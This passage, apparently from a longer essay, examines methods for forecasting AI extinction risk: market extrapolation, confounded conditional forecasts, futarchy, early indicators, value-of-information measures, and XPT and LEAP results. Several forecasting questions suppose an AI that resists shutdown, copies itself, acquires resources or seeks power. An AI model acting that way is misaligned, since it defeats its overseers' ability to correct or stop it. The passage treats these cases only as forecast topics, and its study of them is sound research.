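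In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a Manifold user suggests another way to use payable markets, which is to ask about AI disasters of different sizes and look for a pattern. Deaths from plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, under which each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by the same number. Suppose traders give an 8 percent chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people and 4 percent to one that kills at least ten million. If the probability keeps halving with each tenfold increase, a disaster that kills all eight billion people has about a 0.5 percent chance.

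Nobody can check that the pattern continues that far, and an AI that set out to kill everyone would break it. The prices may also be too poor to extrapolate from. In early 2025, traders in this user's markets gave AI a 56 percent chance of killing at least 10,000 people in one disaster before 2029 and a 55 percent chance of killing at least 1,000. The first chance can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

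### Why two conditional forecasts don't give the effect of a policy

Governments also want to know what would reduce the risk. An organiser might ask for the probability of extinction if governments pause AI development and the probability if they don't. The difference between the two may not be the effect of the pause.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use mask mandates to explain the mistake. Suppose a forecaster must predict American COVID-19 deaths with and without a mandate. She may be convinced that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with the mandate, because governments are most likely to require masks when the epidemic is bad.

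A similar pattern appears in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which asks whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people by 2100. Traders put the probability at 45 percent if someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and 13 percent if nobody does. Very few people had traded, so the numbers mean little. But a shutdown would be evidence that power-seeking systems exist, so the higher probability doesn't imply that shutting one down triples the danger.

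A pause could look harmful in the same way. Suppose that AI's danger has a 20 percent chance of becoming evident and that a pause always halves the risk of extinction.

| | Danger evident | Danger not evident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 5% |
| Extinction risk with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Extinction risk without a pause | 20% | 2% |

A forecaster who believes all this should answer 8.2 percent if governments pause and 2.9 percent if they don't. On the same beliefs, a policy of pausing whatever the evidence would halve the risk, from 5.6 percent if governments never paused to 2.8 percent. A minister who compared only the forecaster's two answers would wrongly conclude that pausing nearly triples the risk.

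The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If only unusually careful and cooperative governments would agree to a pause, the risk would be lower where a pause happened even if the pause itself did nothing. Forecasts conditional on the date of human-level AI have the same problem. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters put existential risk at 50 percent if such AI arrived before 2030 and 12 percent if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. A delay wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by 38 percentage points, because an early arrival would also be evidence that AI was easier to build than expected.

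### The dispute over decision markets

Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 for decision markets, in which traders bet on what will happen under each option and the organiser refunds bets on the options that aren't adopted. He calls government by this method futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, objects that these prices reflect what people would expect after learning of a decision, not what the decision would cause. Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this.

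Suppose coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other. A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and she will win, but if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and she will get her money back. When a user tried this on Manifold, the price of B rose to 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

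Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels bets whenever the price is too low. A trader's payoff doesn't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so her bids can't reveal what she thinks about them. Bets on extinction fail for much the same reason, since no trader could be paid if it happened.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B is badly biased, but argues that this happens only when new information appears after traders set the price and before somebody makes the decision. An organiser can avoid this by announcing the time of the decision and letting well-informed insiders trade beforehand. If she doesn't know when she will want to decide, she can run a new market at each possible time, with waiting as one of the options.

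*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose a market decides whether to approve a bailout when a crisis may be coming. Traders with different information will treat approval as a sign that others see trouble, and may therefore price the bailout as harmful even if it would help. Hanson's fix then depends on both prices reflecting all the traders' information by the time of the decision. That is plausible for a busy market on a company's share price, but less so for a thinly traded one on a national crisis.

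Hanson's conditions would be hard to meet for an AI pause. Governments would probably decide years after the forecasts were made, using evidence the forecasters lacked, and Hanson warns against this. His method could help a government that is about to decide, if traders make bets that can be paid out, such as bets on deaths from AI accidents in the next five years.

### Randomising the decision or assuming it happens now

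Deciding by lottery whether to adopt a policy makes the decision independent of the circumstances that would otherwise have led to it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, which he thinks would do less harm than randomly imposing policies nobody wanted.

In the pause example, the risk is 8.2 percent when governments pause. If a lottery cancelled one of those pauses, the risk would be 16.4 percent, so comparing the two correctly shows that a pause halves the risk. But the organiser has to ask about pauses that the lottery cancelled. If she asks about all worlds without a pause, including those where the lottery cancelled one raises the answer only from 2.9 to 3.1 percent. One of Hanson's readers also raised this point.

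The lottery would also be dangerous. Cancelling 5 percent of the pauses governments wanted would add an average of 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction each time they wanted one. Few governments would accept that risk for a better forecast, and traders wouldn't believe a promise to run the lottery.

A safer-looking version refunds all bets except in the rare cases decided at random, and lets officials use the prices the rest of the time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers a government contract where 1 percent of decisions are random and officials otherwise choose the bidder with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. It calculates that a bad contractor could stake up to about 160 times the contract's value on raising its own market price and still expect to break even, because it would almost always get its stake back. An AI company could do the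 same to avoid a pause.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues instead remove the confounding through the wording of the question. They ask for the probability of an outcome as things stand, and then for its probability if the policy takes effect immediately with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then don't have to wonder what led the government to act. If the policy started in a year, they would have to imagine every state the world might be in by then.

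The forecast "as things stand" already includes the chance that governments adopt the policy later. In the pause example, it is 4.0 percent, against 2.8 percent with an immediate pause. This difference of 1.2 points understates the full effect of a pause, which is 2.8 points. Karger and colleagues suggest a third question that assumes the policy does not take effect immediately, but that forecast would still include the chance of a pause next year. To measure the full effect, the organiser would have to ask about a world in which governments never pause.

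Asking forecasters to assume that a policy is implemented immediately is far easier than holding a lottery, but governments will rarely do what the question assumes, so nobody can score most of the answers, even when the outcome is survivable. A government deciding whether to pause after a serious AI accident also can't rely on a forecast for pausing today, because the accident would change both the danger and what a pause could achieve.

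## Forecasting early indicators

An early indicator is an event that resolves within a few years and should change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction. For example, if forecasters think extinction is more likely in futures where someone has to shut down a power-seeking AI system, news of such a shutdown should raise their estimates, whatever caused it. A conditional forecast can therefore work as a warning even if it misleads a government about a policy. An organiser can pay for accurate forecasts of the indicator itself, since people will almost certainly be alive when it resolves. Finding events that are informative about extinction is harder, and she has to rely on forecasters to say how much each event would change their estimates.

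### From clusters to trees

Karger and colleagues start with question clusters, groups of short-range questions that all bear on one distant outcome. In their example, the outcome is AI disrupting white-collar work by 2040, and experts nominated three early signs of it in 2015. A useful sign correlates strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with the other signs, because if two events always happen together, the second adds no information. A cluster is less noisy than a single indicator, but it doesn't specify how worried to be if two of the three signs appear.

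A conditional tree puts events in order, and forecasters give a probability at every branch. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, starting with whether AI scores above 70 percent on a set of programming problems by 2030.

| AI passes the test by 2030 | World economy grows over 15% a year by 2045 | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 20% |
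| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives a 13.4 percent risk if AI passes the test and 1.4 percent if it fails, so the first question is worth asking. The example of a bad tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, and the risk is about 9 percent either way.

To compare trees, Karger and colleagues proposed an "Evidence Ratio", which is the difference between forecasters' average estimates on the two branches divided by the typical spread of estimates within a branch. An event scores well if it moves forecasters' estimates a long way and brings them closer together. The ratio leaves out an important factor, the probability of the event. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability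 below 1 in 100,000. Small naval clashes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would hardly change the estimates.

### How much an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. She thinks a certain event has a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030, and that if it happens she will raise her estimate to 20 percent. Her estimate if it doesn't happen, x, then has to satisfy

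10% = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x,

which makes x about 5.7 percent. She has a 30 percent chance of moving up by 10 points and a 70 percent chance of moving down by 4.3, so her expected shift is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3 = 6 points.

The two estimates must average back to 10 percent because the event either happens or it doesn't. If she said 20 percent with the event and still 10 percent without it, her numbers would average 13 percent, contradicting the 10 percent she started with. If she expects the news to raise her estimate on balance, she has a reason to raise it now. The expected movements up and down are therefore equal, here 3 points each, and an indicator that would raise her estimate if it happened must lower it at least a little if it doesn't.

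The Forecasting Research Institute calls its measure the value of information. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define it as how much the answer to a question would change a person's belief in expectation. They report it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what she would gain from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen. Their worked illustrations fit a formula based on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p expects a penalty of

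H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An indicator is worth the average amount by which it lowers that penalty. In the example, H(10%) is 0.325, and the average of H(20%) and H(5.7%), weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, is 0.303. An oracle would reduce the penalty to zero, so the indicator is worth about 6.7 percent of the maximum.

The same indicator looks much better when measured in points. It would move her forecast by an expected 6 points, a third of the 18 expected from an oracle. Anyone who quotes a "percentage of the maximum" should therefore also give the formula.

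A shocking event can be useless as an early indicator, because it may not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In the data files for one of its studies, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster, Eve, who puts the risk from AI at 3 percent. She sees a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack would leave her estimate of the AI risk at 3 percent.

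### Interviewing experts for better questions

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find better indicators. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, using the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors. They then named events that would change this estimate a lot and that they considered at least 10 percent likely, in some cases only if an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimates of extinction if it happened.

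The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

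| Question | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |
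| Best question from the forecasting sites: success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |

The ninefold advantage in informativeness is less impressive than it sounds, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them rather than ones that bear on extinction. The best indicators are also poor early warnings. The top one may not resolve until 2050. The second requires something like AI systems freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year, or keeping 5 percent of its adults from voting in a national election. By then the government would probably already know that something had gone wrong.

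With only eight raters, a few unusual answers could reorder the table. But the raters were mostly judging other people's ideas, which makes the table more reliable. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17 percent on average. They gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether AI systems share human goals, which researchers call alignment, and less to concrete harm.

McCaslin and colleagues concede that the method takes a lot of work, and suggest using language models to write or filter the questions, which is more realistic now than when they proposed it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. An organiser could reasonably let AI draft hundreds of candidate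 indicators, but she should be wary of letting it decide how much each one matters until someone has shown that it handles conditionals well. AI does have a clear advantage on large trees, because ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 branches, which no human panel will fill in.

### Twenty-two people look for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The question was whether by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

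The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against the theory that the two camps had never listened to each other.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six experts lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the policy response to AI, which had picked up after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

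Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The researchers turned the best 33 into questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and chose four for closer study. The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, sceptics would have the real-world demonstration they felt was missing. If not, the experts would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

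The researchers calculated that learning the answer to this question would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Otherwise, the two camps' best indicators mostly differed. The experts' were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Neither camp expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from most measures of its abilities.

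Some indicators mattered more to individuals, and at least half of each group had one worth 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing the outcome for certain. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size with an expert who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some good news. Her estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if the news came and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Their sceptic starts at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a warning. His estimate would rise to 3.37 percent if the warning came and fall to 0.41 percent if it didn't.

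Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons why events before 2030 explain so little of the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance that his forecast will ever rise above 1 percent, because otherwise the average of his possible future forecasts would exceed 0.1 percent. The researchers may also have missed better questions, or 2030 may be too far from 2100.

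The camps' longer-range forecasts make that last reason plausible. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the experts. But the experts' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, not far below the experts' 40 percent.

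### What the XPT's first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, all short-range and resolved by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

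| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but one surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, accounts for all the results. Counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. Even the lower ratio reflects understanding of language models more than understanding of extinction.

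Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the median forecasts were 0.60 million tonnes from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

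Across all subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

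Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. An organiser who wants the best forecast of an indicator should therefore use a group's median and compare it with the trend line.

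The correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero, and not statistically significant, for every long-term risk the institute checked. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range judgement. Many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so they did little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. That noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

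### Whether anyone revised

In 2023, Morris wrote that the institute wanted to ask XPT participants to update their long-range forecasts once they knew the short-range results. The institute's summary of the 2025 results contains no revised extinction forecasts. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 may now be more worried about AI, or may have decided that mathematics contests have little to do with extinction.

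Most of the indicators from the 2023 collaboration don't resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues say a possible next step is to check whether forecasters revise their forecasts as they said they would, starting when the study's questions begin to resolve that year. As of December 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have published such a check for either project.

A study of biological risk, announced by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, came closer. The 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters in the study estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. Once AI has a capability, forecasts that were conditional on it apply to the present, and it is fair to ask the people who made them whether they still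 stand by them.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that began in 2025 and can track such revisions as they happen. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded.

The panel has repeated one question so far, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both in the summer of 2025 and in April or May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and nobody had said beforehand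 what would change their mind.

AI has meanwhile advanced faster than the panel predicted. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance, by Alexander's account, of solving one that year, but it had done so by November.

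### How much the speed of progress matters

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, an organiser needs to know how faster progress would affect the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe killing over 10 percent of humanity, a lesser event than extinction. The median expert forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030. It was 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

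If a forecaster holds both of those beliefs, gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance and, for simplicity, expects slow progress otherwise, her overall estimate is 4 percent and her expected shift is 3 points. By the entropy formula, the speed of progress is then worth about 8 percent of the maximum, more than any question in the conditional-trees table. The adversarial collaboration found most measures of AI's abilities to be weak indicators. That is consistent with this result, because matching the best humans at everything is a much bigger step than a higher score on one test.

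But a scenario that broad is hard to resolve, so LEAP asks what share of its panellists will, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 25 percent chance that everybody will. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the predicted shares as probabilities, but corrected this after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

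Precise criteria bring a different problem, which is that they can exclude relevant events. Forecasters in the LEAP survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count, because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had promised to revise if governments intervened would have had good reason to do so that week, even though the official answer to the survey question was still no.

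Forecasting questions also tend to cover easily measured events at the expense of important ones. McCaslin and colleagues found that 48 percent of questions on forecasting sites concerned the speed of AI progress, while 7 percent concerned harm from AI. Among questions based on interviews, the shares were 36 and 20 percent. Benchmark scores are popular because they arrive on schedule and leave little room for dispute. An organiser who picks indicators for those qualities will get forecasts that can be scored reliably but have little bearing on extinction.

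### Nobody pays for the promised revision

An organiser can reward the forecaster in the worked example for the accuracy of her 30 percent, because people will be able to see whether the event happens. The organiser can't do the same for the 10 percent, the 20 percent or the 5.7 percent, which are all estimates of the chance of extinction. Forecasters therefore get no reward for being honest about the link between the indicator and extinction, which is the most important part of the exercise. A sceptic can promise to revise her forecast sharply if the indicator occurs, just to look open-minded, and a campaigner can exaggerate an indicator's importance to get it into the news.

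The averaging rule limits this a little. A forecaster who puts extinction at 10 percent and the event at 30 percent can't claim that the event would raise her estimate above about 33 percent, because 0.3 × 33 is already about 10. But she can get around that limit by misstating her starting estimate as well.

Paying a forecaster in 2030 for keeping her promise would only teach her to repeat her old estimate, and by then she may have good reasons to change it. Suppose she promised to estimate 20 percent if a certain event happened. If it happens but governments have meanwhile signed a strict treaty on AI, she might sincerely estimate 12 percent instead.

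Asking her again just before and just after the event would separate its effect from that of other news, but people come to expect many indicators gradually. If she is already 95 percent sure that the event will happen, her estimate of extinction should be 19.3 percent, and the event will move it by less than one percentage point. A better test is to ask her for both probabilities every few months. As her forecast of the event rises from 30 to 95 percent, her estimate of extinction should rise from 10 to about 19 percent, unless she can name something else that changed.

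Two people can also agree that an event happened but disagree about what kind of event it was. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried expert imagines a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. METR (2025) had a similar difficulty with measures of how well AI can do AI research. Some experts thought automating this research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

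### When both camps expect the same thing

Morris notes that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on many of the XPT's short-range questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. LEAP has produced more examples of similar forecasts. Both groups gave a 50 percent chance of the government restriction. Experts gave a 62 percent chance, and superforecasters 70 percent, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Because these forecasts are so close, the outcomes won't show that one group foresaw the events and the other didn't.

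If two forecasters agree on how likely a warning event is, they also shouldn't expect the gap between their extinction forecasts to narrow on average. Suppose an expert puts extinction at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.2 percent, and both give the event a 10 percent chance. If it happens, the expert will move to 40 percent and the sceptic to 1 percent. If it doesn't, they will move to 17.8 and 0.1 percent under the averaging rule. The gap starts at 19.8 points, and it widens to 39 if the event happens or narrows to 17.7 if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 19.8 points.

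We can expect an indicator to narrow the gap between the two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the expert had given the event a 50 percent chance, with an estimate of 30 percent if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. An observer who takes the midpoint of the two forecasters' probabilities for the event, 30 percent, would expect the gap to shrink to 15.6 points. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that no single question will do much to narrow the gap between people who disagree as much as its participants did, since they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

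Superforecasters and experts do disagree on one XPT question that resolves in 2030, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't. Most indicators that sceptics consider remote and worried people consider possible are lopsided in this way, so even if years pass without a warning, the sceptics will gain very little credit for having been right.

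In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because, if people whose reasoning the forecasters trust changed their minds, that would suggest surprising new evidence had appeared. An organiser can ask forecasters what their peers believe now and check the answers within days.

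## Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

An organiser who pays forecasters for predicting their peers' answers can reward even judgements that earlier methods left unpaid, such as how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. But to earn the money, a forecaster has to report what she expects others to say, which may differ from what she believes.

The XPT used a method of this kind, reciprocal scoring, for its distant questions. As Karger and colleagues set it out in 2021, it has four steps:

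1. The organiser recruits forecasters with accurate records on questions that have resolved.
2. She divides them into separate groups. Members of a group can share research and argue, but they can't see what the other group is doing.
3. Each forecaster submits a number, knowing that the organiser will compare it with the median of the other group's numbers.
4. The organiser calculates the medians and pays each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her number and the other group's median.

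Karger and colleagues describe the prize as inversely proportional to the squared distance. Taken literally, that would make an exact match worth an infinite sum. A safer formula is

$100 × (1 − (q − m)²),

where q is the forecaster's number and m is the other group's median. Like an ordinary Brier prize, it barely penalises errors near zero.

The organiser can fix that by measuring the distance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, 0.1 percent is as far from 1 percent as 50 percent is from 91 percent. The measure works for a group's median because the median is nearly always between zero and 100 percent. An accuracy prize couldn't use it, because an event that has happened has infinite log-odds.

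Lehmann describes a variant that rewards everyone in a group according to the distance between the two groups' medians. One member of a group of 50 can hardly shift its median, so she gains almost nothing by being dishonest or by working hard. Paying members individually gives her a reason to do the research, but also to adjust her answer.

### Output agreement and proxy scoring

Output agreement is a simpler rule that pays two people for giving the same or similar answers. The online game ESP used it to label over a hundred million images. Two players saw the same picture and scored when both typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case her partner doesn't know the species.

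Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Common knowledge is what both players know, both know that both know, and so on, so it excludes anything a forecaster has learned privately. They also prove that no rule for unverifiable answers can guarantee more than this unless the organiser assumes something about how the participants' information is related. Nearly every such rule also has equilibria in which people ignore what they know.

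Matching yes-or-no answers can be even worse. In one of their examples, three possible situations have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The correct answer is "yes" in the first and "no" in the other two. Amanda can only tell whether she is in the first situation, and Ben can only tell whether he is in the third.

When Amanda knows the answer is "no", there is a 58 percent chance that she is in the second situation, where Ben thinks "yes" is slightly more likely. She therefore says "yes" to match him. Ben can work this out, so he always says "yes" too. In the third situation, both say "yes" even though both know the answer is "no". If they instead reported the probability of "yes" and lost money according to the squared distance between their reports, the same reasoning would lead both to report 40 percent, the figure they would give from common knowledge alone.

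An organiser should therefore ask for a probability rather than ask whether the risk is above, say, 1 percent. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) examines another problem with such thresholds. People whose impressions fall close to the threshold may gain by answering dishonestly, and as they do, the point at which people actually switch from "no" to "yes" can drift.

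Proxy scoring compares a forecast with an aggregate of many forecasts. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, take the quadratic rule that underlies the Brier score and put the aggregate in the place of the outcome:

1 − (q − proxy)².

A forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the value she expects the proxy to have. If she puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent but expects the proxy to be 3 percent, she maximises her score by reporting 3 percent. The rule is therefore proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true probability. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any real aggregate will be slightly biased and that dishonest equilibria exist, but they think forecasters may not know the bias well enough to exploit it.

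Their own proxy would be a poor choice for extinction. They take the mean forecast, m, and push it away from 50 percent with the formula

m²/(m² + (1 − m)²).

This makes sense when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80 percent of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Two people each toss it once in private, see heads, and put the chance of heads on the next toss at 68 percent. Their combined evidence supports a forecast of about 76 percent. The formula turns a mean forecast of 3 percent for extinction into 0.1 percent, but forecasters who say 3 percent after reading the same few reports don't have independent evidence. Witkowski and colleagues note that the mean needs no adjustment when people's information overlaps completely.

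Reciprocal scoring is close to proxy scoring, with the median forecast of a separate group of proven forecasters as the proxy. The target can change a great deal depending on how the forecasts are combined. If five other forecasters answer 0.5, 1, 2, 8 and 30 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 8.3 percent.

| Rule | What the organiser compares a forecast with | Target here |
|---|---|---|
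| Output agreement | One other forecaster, chosen at random | Any of the five answers |
| Proxy scoring, plain mean | The mean forecast | 8.3% |
| Proxy scoring, adjusted mean | The mean after the formula above | 0.8% |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other group's median | 2% |

### Why the careful answer might win

Astral Codex Ten's 2021 blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hope behind reciprocal scoring, which is that groups who expect each other to aim for accuracy will naturally settle on the most accurate answer. In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere (2022) objects that the method resembles economist John Maynard Keynes's imagined beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that others will pick. Forecasters would then predict which opinion will be mainstream, whether or not it is right. The outcome depends on what forecasters expect of one another.

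Karger and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Any shared answer, including zero, is then an equilibrium, because a forecaster who alone changes their answer loses the prize.

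Karger and colleagues add two assumptions to rule out every answer but the careful one. The first is that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious work, and the others know that someone will. The second, which the researchers call a common prior, is that all three expect careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, even if they don't know who the careful forecaster is. The same holds with a million forecasters.

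But one careful person is enough only because a single different answer means nobody wins the prize. Karger and colleagues recommend a different payment for real tournaments, based on medians, for which the argument is weaker. Suppose there are two groups of 50 forecasters, and in each group 24 are careful and 26 answer zero. Both medians are zero, so a lazy forecaster would lose money by switching to the careful answer. For the careful equilibrium to be the only one, forecasters must expect at least about half of the other group to do the work whatever happens.

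Weak forecasters can cause the same problem without being lazy. As Astral Codex Ten observes, good forecasters will predict a bad answer if they know the other group is mostly bad forecasters. Selecting superforecasters helps, provided they all know that the others are good and that the others know this too.

The assumption that careful forecasters will agree is harder to defend for extinction. Superforecasters and AI experts both did serious work in the XPT, but their median forecasts for extinction from AI still differed about eightfold. A forecaster who repeats that work to predict another group's forecast can't count on reaching the same number, so she also has to guess who is in the group. She could also skip the research and rely on the XPT's published medians, since she can expect everyone else to have seen them too.

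### Bias, laziness and collusion

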